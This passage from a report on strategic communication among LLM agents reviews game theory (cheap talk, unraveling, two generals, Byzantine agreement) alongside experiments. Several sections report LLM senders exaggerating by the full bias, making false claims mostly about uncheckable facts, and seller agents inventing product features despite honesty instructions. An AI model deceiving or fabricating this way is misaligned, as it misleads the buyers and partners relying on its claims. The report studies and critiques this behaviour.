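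| What the sender states | Receiver believes the number | Receiver corrects for the sender's habit | Receiver only asks whether the number is above 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| The state plus the bias | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Only the interval | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Adding the bias to the request works much better than telling the exact truth when the receiver believes the request, and no worse when the receiver corrects for the bias. It does worse only with the third receiver. If A needs 20 boxes and asks for 32, that receiver interprets the request as "a lot" and sends 63.

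The models never faced any of these receivers. The researchers estimated afterwards what a receiver could learn from the messages, which amounts to assuming the second kind of receiver. They point out that naming only an interval would have increased the sender's losses in that setting. Telling the models the number of intervals raised their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The results therefore don't show what the models would do if vague messages reduced their losses.

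The models show little sign of reluctance to lie. Suppose that discomfort from overstating the state by x lowers the sender's payoff by k × x², and that the sender expects the receiver to believe it. With a bias of b, its best overstatement is b/(1 + k), which is less than b whenever k is above zero. The models added the full bias, even when the prompt stressed honesty. At zero bias they stated the exact truth, but they had nothing to gain from lying in that case.

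It may be unfair to call these messages lies. Most were bare numbers, and the prompt said that the receiver would choose an action after reading them, so "0.62" could be a recommendation rather than a claim about the state. The payoff prompt also stated that the model's goal was an action close to the state plus the bias, so the model could produce its message by adding the two numbers. Requiring a full sentence, such as "the state is 0.62", would better test whether the models lie. For now, the simplest account is that the models requested the action that matched their assigned goal, without accounting for how a suspicious receiver would react.

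Human senders also reveal more than the theory predicts, and human receivers rely on their messages more than it predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) found both effects, and *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found them with Taiwanese participants. One explanation is that people dislike lying, and another is that they reason only a few steps ahead, starting from the assumption that messages are true.

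*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tested both explanations. In one of its games, the sender sees whether a colour is blue or green, and the message conveys no information in the only equilibrium, because a sender who sees green gains by saying "blue". Players worked in pairs and explained their advice to a teammate, which revealed what they expected of their opponents. Most of the truthful senders were doing what paid best given those expectations, although the expectations were often wrong. People's truthfulness in a task with no opponent was a poor predictor of their truthfulness in the game. Few of the human truth-tellers in this experiment therefore seem to have been sacrificing anything for honesty, and the same may be true of the models.

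Later versions of the theory explain exaggeration better. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) assumes that some receivers believe whatever they hear. Senders then inflate their messages, the messages carry more information than in the standard model, and the naive receivers are worse off. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) also derives inflated claims, by assuming a cost of lying.

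Some LLM receivers are naive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four models choose between an honest product listing and the same listing with invented features added. Every model picked the one with invented features at least 80% of the time, so sellers gain by exaggerating to such buyers.

### Claims that a receiver can partly check

B's agent can look up a pallet's expiry date, but it can't easily find out how carefully A's staff stored it. If making and checking every claim took no money or effort, the classic prediction would be *unraveling*. The hospital with the freshest stock would show its dates. B would then assume that any hospital that stayed silent had older stock, so the hospital with the next-freshest stock would show its dates too, and eventually only the hospital with the oldest stock would stay silent.

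*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk for the cases in between. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver tries to estimate them. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only two to eight checks, and each one reduces its payoff. The sender wants some of the estimates to be accurate and others to be too favourable. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and it is penalised if a check exposes a lie.

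Five models each played both roles, with 90 games per pairing at each game size. The table shows how the senders behaved in the 12-fact games. All figures except the payoff are weighted by how important each fact was to the sender, and the two columns on false claims also account for how far each claim was from the truth.

| Sender | Facts left out | False claims, checkable facts | False claims, uncheckable facts | Average payoff |
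|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Of the four models that lied, three lied more about facts that the receiver could not check, as their incentives would predict. GPT-4.1-mini told no lies and earned only slightly less than the highest-earning model that lied. Its honesty may reflect weak strategic reasoning rather than a preference for telling the truth, since it was the only model without extended reasoning and did by far the worst as a receiver.

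Mahmud and colleagues say that models that are better senders are generally worse receivers. The four reasoning models' rankings in the two roles are nearly opposite. But GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles when results from the two game sizes were combined, and five models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers reran the pairing of Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. With free claims and no checks, Grok lied far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every stated fact, Grok almost stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checking and least accurate with none. The classic theories predict this pattern, though the evidence comes from a single pairing.

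Unraveling, however, did not happen. In the 24-fact games, senders left out at least half of the facts by weight. Three of the five receivers (Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini) still assumed, on average, that the missing facts were about as good as usual. Some leniency made sense, because senders had to give something up to make a claim and might have left facts out just to avoid that. But if a receiver never treats silence as a bad sign, a sender can safely hide bad news from it.

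*Lies and consequences* (2019) proves that communication can be fully truthful in equilibrium even when the receiver has only a small chance of detecting a lie. But most of the MixTalk senders lied about checkable facts even though they faced checks and penalties.

### Messages make play steadier

Messages can also change what agents do without giving them useful information. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play four ten-round games. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent its partner one sentence before every move. The agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five, all of which described the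 game as a social or team situation. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had earlier found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma alone, using a different measure.

Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated, by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game. This doesn't follow from the agents being steadier, since an agent that always defects is steady too. From cheap-talk theory, we would expect a larger gain in the stag hunt, where promises to cooperate are credible, than in the prisoner's dilemma. The similar gains suggest that something other than credible information helped raise cooperation.

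Part of the explanation is that, without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B switched moves in more than 90% of rounds. They did so even in a game called Harmony, in which cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Messages largely stopped the switching.

The researchers also replayed recorded games with different text in place of the latest message and measured how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points, but unrelated text also reduced it by 7. For Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, although having messages throughout the game cut switching by 73.5 points. Granite may have switched less because of its own earlier promises, or because a more consistent history gradually built up. Adding a message channel to a system of small models may well make cooperation steadier, but that isn't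 evidence that the agents believe one another.

### Rules under which lying doesn't pay

Designers can choose rules that make honesty each agent's best strategy. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin took this approach in *Rules of Encounter* (1994), a book on negotiation between programs with different owners. They distinguished three kinds of negotiation, which they called domains. In a task-oriented domain, each agent has jobs to do and may save effort by exchanging them. In a state-oriented domain, agents want to bring about particular conditions and can get in each other's way. In a worth-oriented domain, agents put a value on each possible outcome, so they can settle for achieving part of a goal.

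A task-oriented delivery problem shows how an agent can gain by lying. Suppose two hospitals share a depot and each has samples for the same two laboratories, one 1 km from the depot and the other 2 km away in the opposite direction. Each hospital's courier would drive 6 km if working alone. Under the negotiation rule, the hospitals' agents declare their deliveries and choose the division of work that maximises the product of the two hospitals' savings.

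If both tell the truth, one courier drives 2 km to the near laboratory and the other drives 4 km to the far one. A coin toss decides who goes where, so each hospital's courier drives 3 km on average.

Now suppose A hides its sample for the near laboratory. A then appears to need a trip of only 4 km, so sending A to the far laboratory would seem to save A nothing. The only division that appears to benefit both hospitals sends A to the near laboratory and B to the far one. A drives 2 km for certain and delivers the hidden sample on the same trip.

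An *all-or-nothing deal* removes the advantage. One courier makes all the declared deliveries, and the agents negotiate only the probability that A's courier will be the one. If both are truthful, that probability is 1/2, and each again expects to drive 3 km. If A hides the sample, the probability falls to 1/3. But whenever B's courier makes the trip, A still has to drive 2 km to deliver the hidden sample. A now expects to drive

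1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 2 = 3.3 km,

which is worse than telling the truth.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that an agent can't gain by lying about its tasks under all-or-nothing deals if the domain is *concave*. A domain is concave if adding a task to a list never increases the total work by more than adding it to only part of that list would. An LLM agent that doesn't calculate the expected distance might still hide the sample.

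### Penalties based on complaints

The operator of a marketplace often can't check what sellers claim. Yang and colleagues built a simulated market from real product catalogues, with listings written by LLM agents running on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even when the agents were told to be honest, 63–80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. None of the six wordings of the instruction that were tested worked reliably for all four models. A warning about damage to the seller's reputation worked best, but it helped only the two commercial models, which still made up 48% and 43% of the features they added when told to win at all costs.

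The operator in this market sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied customers by mistake. After each round, it lowers a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ protects honest sellers. About 5% of satisfied customers complain, so the researchers set τ at 7.5%, and complaints below that level cost nothing. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because customers whom they mislead are less likely to complain. With λ at 3.6, each excess complaint costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none.

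Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the allowance and 96% under the beta reputation system, a standard method of scoring past conduct. The allowance could let a perfectly calculating seller mislead about 2% of buyers without penalty. The language models couldn't do this when told to try. They invented 47–77% of their additions, and their reputations collapsed.

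The penalty alone hardly changed what the agents wrote, even though it cost them sales. Fabrication fell only when the program also responded to a drop in reputation by asking the agent, in a note added to the prompt, to reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation and sales. The note did not mention honesty. When the program kept the note in later prompts, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two commercial ones. Explaining the link between false claims, reputation and sales in every prompt worked less well and left fabrication near 50%.

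Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience. As evidence, they show that agents kept inventing features when lying carried no penalty, and that a general invitation to reflect, given at the same moments as the note, had no effect. But they didn't test the note itself at those moments without a penalty. They also report that showing the note in every round made agents more honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note's wording may therefore have caused much of the increase in honesty, with the penalty mainly determining when the agent saw it.

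A marketplace operator can impose the penalty, but the seller's owner controls the prompt where the note would go. An owner has a reason to add the note if they care about future sales, but not if they plan to sell quickly and leave.

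## Can agents coordinate when messages are lost, hidden or altered?

Agents with no reason to lie can still fail to coordinate if a message goes missing. In the bulk order described earlier, each hospital gets 4 if both join, 0 if it joins alone and 3 if it orders separately. Suppose the supplier tells only hospital A about the discount, and A must tell hospital B over a link that sometimes loses messages. A wants to join only if B has heard about the discount, and B wants to join only if A will.

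*Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (Gray, 1978) presents this problem as a story about two generals camped on opposite hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. Neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. The confirmation also arrives, but B doesn't know that it did, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A must confirm the confirmation, and so on.

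Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a proof that no number of messages is enough. It works by removing the last message:

1. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after n messages have arrived, and no plan can do it with fewer.
2. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't.
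3. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other general must also attack without the last message.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and n − 1 would have been enough, which contradicts step 1.

The number n also can't be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack. The proof applies even when every messenger gets through, because each general must still allow for the possibility that one didn't.

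### Why the generals need common knowledge

Halpern and Moses trace the problem to common knowledge. Each message that arrives adds at most one more level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires every level. They prove that under any plan that guarantees a joint attack, the attack must be common knowledge when it happens. They also prove that if messages can always get lost, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them, so under such a plan the generals never attack.

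Other tasks need only a few levels. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses use, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy. But Alice didn't know that Bob knew it, because he would see no mud if her forehead were clean. After the announcement, both answer no to the first question. Bob would have answered yes if he had seen no mud, so Alice concludes that her forehead is muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. If the father had told each child in secret, neither could ever have proved that their own forehead was muddy.

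Agents may be unable to reach common knowledge even when no message is lost. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) consider a link that always delivers within a fixed time, say one second. If a message doesn't state when it was sent, each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the sender and receiver never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message states its sending time, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge one second later. Fagin and colleagues suggest measuring time in coarser units or settling for less than perfect coordination. The hospitals need only join by Friday, so a lost message matters to them but a one-second delay doesn't.

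### When confirmations make things worse

The generals insist on certainty, but an agent that compares expected payoffs can act with less. A gains by joining the bulk order if 4 times the chance that B joins is at least 3, so a chance of 75% is enough. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even a large number of confirmations may not provide that much confidence.

In this game, only one player learns which of two situations both players are in. Their computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. To apply this to the hospitals, suppose the supplier offers the discount in half of all weeks, joining when there is no offer has a payoff of 0, and the link loses one message in ten.

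- **There is no offer.** A orders separately.
- **B has received nothing.** The chance that there is an offer is only 9%, so B orders separately.
- **A has sent the notice but received no confirmation.** Either the link lost the notice (probability 0.1) or B received it and the link lost the confirmation (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that B received nothing is therefore 0.1/0.19, or 53%. In that case B orders separately, so the chance that B joins is at most 47%. That is below 75%, and A orders separately.
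- **B has confirmed the notice but heard nothing more.** By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that A never got the confirmation and will order separately. B does too.

The same step applies after any number of messages, so the hospitals order separately whether two or two hundred messages have arrived. It also applies at any loss rate, because an agent waiting for a reply should always think its own message is more likely to have been lost than the reply.

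Without the confirmations, the hospitals could have coordinated. If A sends one notice and expects no reply, it can be 90% sure that B has received it, and both can join. With automatic confirmations, A sometimes gets no reply, which lowers its confidence to 47%, so it orders separately. At every later stage, each hospital then doubts whether the other has missed a reply and will order separately.

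The argument assumes that both agents follow the whole chain of reasoning and that each is certain the other does. People rarely reason through so many steps. If A suspects that B will stop after two or three steps, A may benefit from joining once several confirmations have arrived.

*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* shows that the players can coordinate if a mediator informs both of them in the same way. Suppose the supplier sends a separate notice to each hospital. A hospital that receives one can be 90% sure that the other has too, so both join. With these payoffs, this works as long as the link loses no more than a quarter of the notices.

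### Accepting a small risk

Practical systems do not require certainty. For example, A might send several copies of the notice and join whether or not any arrive, while B joins if at least one does.

| Copies sent | Chance that none arrives | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.96 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.996 |

All three payoffs are higher than the 3 that A gets by ordering separately. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which rules out only guaranteed coordination.

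Confirmations are still useful because A can stop sending once one arrives, but A should join even if none does. If B confirms every copy it receives and A hears nothing after sending three, there is still an 85% chance that B has the notice. B will join alone in 0.6% of cases if A orders separately whenever it hears nothing, but A will join alone in only 0.1% if it always joins.

These figures assume that the link loses each message independently. If it sometimes fails for a whole day, all the copies are lost together and sending more doesn't help. Extra copies also don't help if the agents relaying the notice gradually change its meaning, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn.

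The risk is also much higher if an adversary chooses which messages to destroy. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised a method for this case, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines it in terms of what the agents know. One agent draws a secret number between 1 and R and attaches it to its messages. Over R rounds, each agent counts how many levels of "everyone knows" the group has reached, and acts only if its count is at least the secret number. The adversary can make the agents' counts differ by one, but they then disagree only if the secret number equals the higher count. The adversary can't see the number, so its chance of making them disagree is 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a lower risk. Reducing the risk to 0.1% would therefore take 1,000 rounds, compared with three copies when losses are random.

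A non-exhaustive search found no experiments that test LLM agents on the coordinated attack problem with lost messages. Such a test would be easy to build. With the hospitals' payoffs and a 10% loss rate, agents that weigh the probabilities as above should join after sending or receiving a single notice. If they also follow Rubinstein's reasoning, they should stop joining when the experimenter adds automatic confirmations.

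*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) studies a related problem, in which messages arrive but agents can't read them all. Its agents schedule meetings or form groups before a request expires, and the researchers record whether each agent read the relevant message. A sender waiting for an answer can't tell an unread message from a lost one. Agents can also fail to coordinate when their messages get through. In *AgentsNet* (2025), LLM agents solve problems by messaging only their neighbours in a network. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other cases, agents assumed a strategy at the start and followed it without telling anyone.

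### One word to the whole group

Stag hunt experiments show how much a working message channel can help. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a four-player version. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0. A hare hunter always gets 3. An agent should therefore hunt stag if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that all three others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs to be about 67% sure of each.

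The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, they never cooperated. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%. The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. In groups of two pairs of related models, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%.

Cheap talk theory allows for this result, because a promise to cooperate is credible in a stag hunt. But the prompts differed in more than whether agents could send messages. The prompt without messages asked agents to consider "the risk of coordination failure", while the prompt for choosing a word told them to send something to help them coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou don't state how many stag hunt games they ran. A control in which agents broadcast an irrelevant word would have shown how much of the increase came from the words themselves.

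They also report the same jump, from 0% to 100%, in a public goods game with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. The pool grew fourfold and the four players split it equally, so players got back exactly one token for each token they contributed. Contributing cost nothing, and a promise to contribute was as believable as the word "stag". When the pool grew only 1.6-fold, contributing had a cost. Messages then raised contributions by the four original models from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens because players could pay to punish one another and did so more.

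### Hiding some of the messages

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested what happens when agents can't see every message. They used the same stag hunt and four models, with 20 games of five rounds in each condition. In a *ring*, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words, so one player's word was hidden from it. In a *star*, the central agent saw every word, and the others saw only the central agent's. Some prompts told the agents about these limits and others didn't. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

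| Whose words agents saw | Prompt stated the limits | Prompt didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70 | 100 |
| Neighbours' only (ring) | 5 | 100 |
| Centre's only (star) | 0 | 80 |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents reasoned about hidden information, not because they lacked it. They suggest that agents who know of unseen players start to worry about what those players intend.

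The wording of the prompts explains part of the gap. Groups that saw every word cooperated fully in 70% of rounds with one prompt and 100% with the other. The prompts that described the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players, so an agent in a ring couldn't know that a word was missing. That omission may also affect groups that see every word. In a separate baseline, where the prompt gave the number of players but didn't mention visibility, such groups cooperated fully in 77% of rounds.

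The conditions also differed in how much of the past agents could see. When the prompt didn't mention the limits, the program removed unseen players' words and moves from the history as well, so an agent would have been less likely to learn of an earlier defection.

Wording is a less likely explanation for the fall from 70% to 5%, because both figures come from prompts that stated the limits and the number of players. Knowing that a word was hidden probably made agents more cautious, but this isn't evidence that they were reasoning about missing common knowledge. Each agent in the ring lacked more basic information, one player's stated intention. An experimenter could test for common knowledge by showing every agent all four words and varying only whether the agents know that the others have seen them too. The father's public announcement differs from telling each child in secret in the same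 way.

In theory, the ring groups could also cooperate, because all four players hunting stag is an equilibrium with or without messages. If an agent believed both neighbours, it needed only a 30% chance that the hidden player would hunt stag to make hunting stag worthwhile. Llama hunted stag in 67% of its choices in the ring and Qwen in 59%, compared with 8% for DeepSeek and 7% for Mixtral.

According to Halpern and Moses, agents can safely act as though a fact were common knowledge if nothing they ever observe will contradict it. This fits the groups that didn't know about the limits. In the ring, each agent could act as though everyone had seen everyone say "stag", and nothing it saw contradicted this. An operator who tried to do the same by hiding the network's layout from its agents would be relying on the unseen members to cooperate.

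### One agent that always sends a false signal

In another condition, El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. The group never succeeded, but the rules made success impossible because a single hare hunter causes the hunt to fail. The result therefore does not show how well LLM agents cope with deception. The theory of Byzantine agreement addresses how many faulty members a group can tolerate under less strict rules.

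The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, before they had any reason for doubt, and 43% of the time in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in every game against the program, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents averaged 2.42 points a round, and Qwen and Llama agents averaged 0.45.

El Mir and colleagues call this difference an "alignment tax" on cooperative models. But continuing to hunt stag helped nobody here, because the hunt could not succeed and a hare hunter gets 3 regardless. In the last round of one game, after four failures, Qwen's reasoning still described the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust. This looks more like a failure to learn from earlier rounds than generosity.

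### Reversing what agents do

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiment as a test of corrupted communication. In the main setting, five copies of one model took turns announcing "stag" or "hare" with a one-sentence reason. Each stag hunter got 4 points if at least three agents hunted stag, and 0 otherwise. Each hare hunter always got 2. In each game, the program picked some agents at random and reversed all their moves, both in the public record and in the game itself. It also had the model write a new reason to match each reversed move. The researchers used seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

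*Intended success* applies the three-stag rule to the moves the agents chose, and *executed success* applies it to the moves after reversal. When one agent in five had its move reversed, both rates were 97%. When four in five did, intended success was 78% and executed success was 12%.

Arithmetic explains most of that fall. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses two of those choices, three stag hunters remain and the hunt succeeds. If it reverses three, only two remain and the hunt fails, however well the agents coordinated. If it reverses four, the hunt can succeed only if at least two of those four agents chose hare, so agents that are more willing to cooperate are more likely to fail.

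The smaller fall in intended success, from 97% to 78%, may show that agents responded to what they saw. Across the experiment, agents were more likely to choose stag when more of the earlier public moves had been stag. A simple rule of choosing stag when the share of stag announcements so far makes success likely enough matched 83% of 2,852 decisions by agents whose moves the program left alone. Llama-3.1-8B's decisions matched it only 62% of the time. But the experiment had no five-agent games without reversals, so we can't tell how often these groups would have cooperated without them.

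Agents may also have kept cooperating because of their instructions. With four agents reversed, the remaining agent averaged 1.44 points a round, less than the 2 it could have earned by always hunting hare. But agents were instructed to help the group reach the best equilibrium, and weren't asked to maximise their own scores.

The design can't isolate the effect of a faulty channel because it changes the moves along with the messages. When the record showed "hare" for a reversed agent, that agent did hunt hare, so the record was accurate about the moves and only the reason attached to it was invented. In this report's terms, the agents faced action errors, not message corruption. To test the channel, an experimenter would have to alter the record but carry out the moves the agents chose. An agent might then read "hare" from a partner that was hunting stag, much as B's agent might read an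 order for 400 boxes when A had asked for 40. Liu and colleagues leave that condition to future work.

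## Can a group agree when some members are faulty?

In a stag hunt that needs every member, one agent that always hunts hare ruins the hunt. But many group decisions need only the reliable members to agree. Suppose agents for seven hospitals must settle how many boxes of gloves each hospital will put into a shared reserve. If one agent is broken or dishonest, the other six can go ahead without it, as long as they all settle on the same number.

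Agreement is hard to guarantee because a faulty agent can tell different members different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), showed that three processors can't tolerate a fault in one of them, though engineers had generally assumed they could. The best-known version of the argument is a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

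A commanding general orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and each lieutenant tells the other which order he received. One of the three may be a traitor. A plan works if the loyal lieutenants always do the same thing, and if they obey the commander whenever he is loyal.

Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

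- **Lieutenant 2 is the traitor.** The commander ordered both to attack and Lieutenant 2 is lying, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- **The commander is the traitor.** He gave the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He has to attack in the first case, so he also attacks in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys his order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, then, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats. Further messages don't help if the traitor keeps making the same claims.

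A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

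In general, a group needs at least 3B + 1 members to tolerate B faulty ones. Six generals, for example, can't tolerate two traitors. If they could, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six, and one traitor among the three would control only two parts. The three generals could then tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

Seven generals can tolerate two traitors, but they need an extra round in which they report what others told them about the order. Passing on one order takes 156 messages. If each of seven hospitals shares a number this way, the total is 1,092 messages.

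The bound of 3B + 1 depends on several conditions. Every message arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it. Members work in synchronous rounds, so they can tell when a message is missing. A faulty member can send different messages to different peers, and can misreport what others told it. Lamport and colleagues also assume that every non-faulty member carries out the algorithm correctly.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier. A lieutenant can then show the others the commander's signed order, so a commander who signs two conflicting orders reveals himself as a traitor. Three generals are enough to cope with one traitor, and the loyal lieutenants can agree on an order however many traitors there are. For the group to decide by majority vote, the reliable members must still outnumber the B faulty ones, which takes at least 2B + 1 members. A signature proves who sent a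 message, but not that its contents are true.

Without any limit on delays, even a single crash can prevent agreement. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson assumed that nobody lies and every message eventually arrives, but that one member may stop without warning. The others can't tell whether a silent member has stopped or is only slow. They may wait for ever if they don't decide without it, but its late message might have changed the decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that for any deterministic algorithm, some pattern of delays keeps the group undecided for ever. Practical systems avoid this by setting time limits. An algorithm can also avoid it by making random choices, which let it finish with probability 1.

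### Trimming the extreme values

When agents must agree on a number, they can use a simpler method than relaying everyone's reports. Suppose five honest hospital agents propose 20, 22, 23, 24 and 26 boxes, and two faulty agents both propose 50. The average is 30.7, which is more than any honest agent proposed. If each honest agent first drops the two highest and two lowest numbers, only 23, 24 and 26 remain.

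Dolev, Lynch and colleagues proved in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986) that if at most B members are faulty, dropping the B highest and B lowest numbers leaves only numbers within the honest agents' range. A number above that range could survive only if the agent had dropped B others at least as high, which would take B + 1 faulty members.

The faulty agents can still send contradictory messages. Suppose they tell hospital X "50" and hospital Y "0". X keeps 23, 24 and 26, while Y keeps 20, 22 and 23. Under Dolev and colleagues' rule, each agent averages the lowest remaining number and every Bth number after it. With B = 2, X averages 23 and 26 to get 24.5, and Y averages 20 and 23 to get 21.5. The honest proposals were up to 6 boxes apart, and the new ones are 3 apart.

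With at least 3B + 1 members, the gap at least halves every round. After three rounds, the honest hospitals' figures differ by at most 0.75 of a box. They could still end up one box apart after rounding, because the method guarantees only approximate agreement.

### Language models on the same task

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave LLM agents a similar problem. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement counted as valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

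Even with no faulty members, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Mentioning that there might be malicious agents also made agreement less likely. Without that warning, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%, and its groups took about half as long to agree.

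The researchers then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs per setting. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced agreement. When groups failed, they usually ran out of time and rarely stopped without a valid agreement.

The stopping rule probably made this worse. An honest agent that sees eight matching numbers and one that differs can't tell whether the agent that disagrees is faulty, so it can't be sure that the honest agents have agreed. The classical algorithms avoid this problem by running for a fixed number of rounds. The prompt that warned of malicious agents also stated that *all* agents had to propose the same number to win, although the scoring counted only the honest ones. An agent that took this literally would never vote to stop while a saboteur kept proposing a different number.

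Anand and Pappas used a fixed number of rounds and no vote, and their agents still often failed to agree. Fifteen honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, seeing only the previous round's proposals. The bound allows up to seven faulty members alongside these 15. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of ten runs in which the honest agents agreed. Temperature controls how random the model's output is.

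| Temperature | Filter | No faulty members | Two faulty | Four faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.3 | trimming | – | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | none | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | trimming | – | 100 | 100 |
| 0.7 | none | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | trimming | – | 100 | 90 |

With six faulty members, which is still within the bound, the unfiltered groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. In the main experiment, with 30 runs per setting, trimming raised agreement to about 100%.

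Ten runs are too few to compare neighbouring cells, but the effect of the filter is too large to be chance. Part of that effect is unrelated to removing lies, since agreement rose from 60% to 100% when the program dropped six numbers from each end in groups with no faulty members. Each agent then had to choose among three nearby numbers instead of fifteen scattered ones, which is easier for a small model. In a network where not every agent could reach every other, the unfiltered groups already did well and the filter added little.

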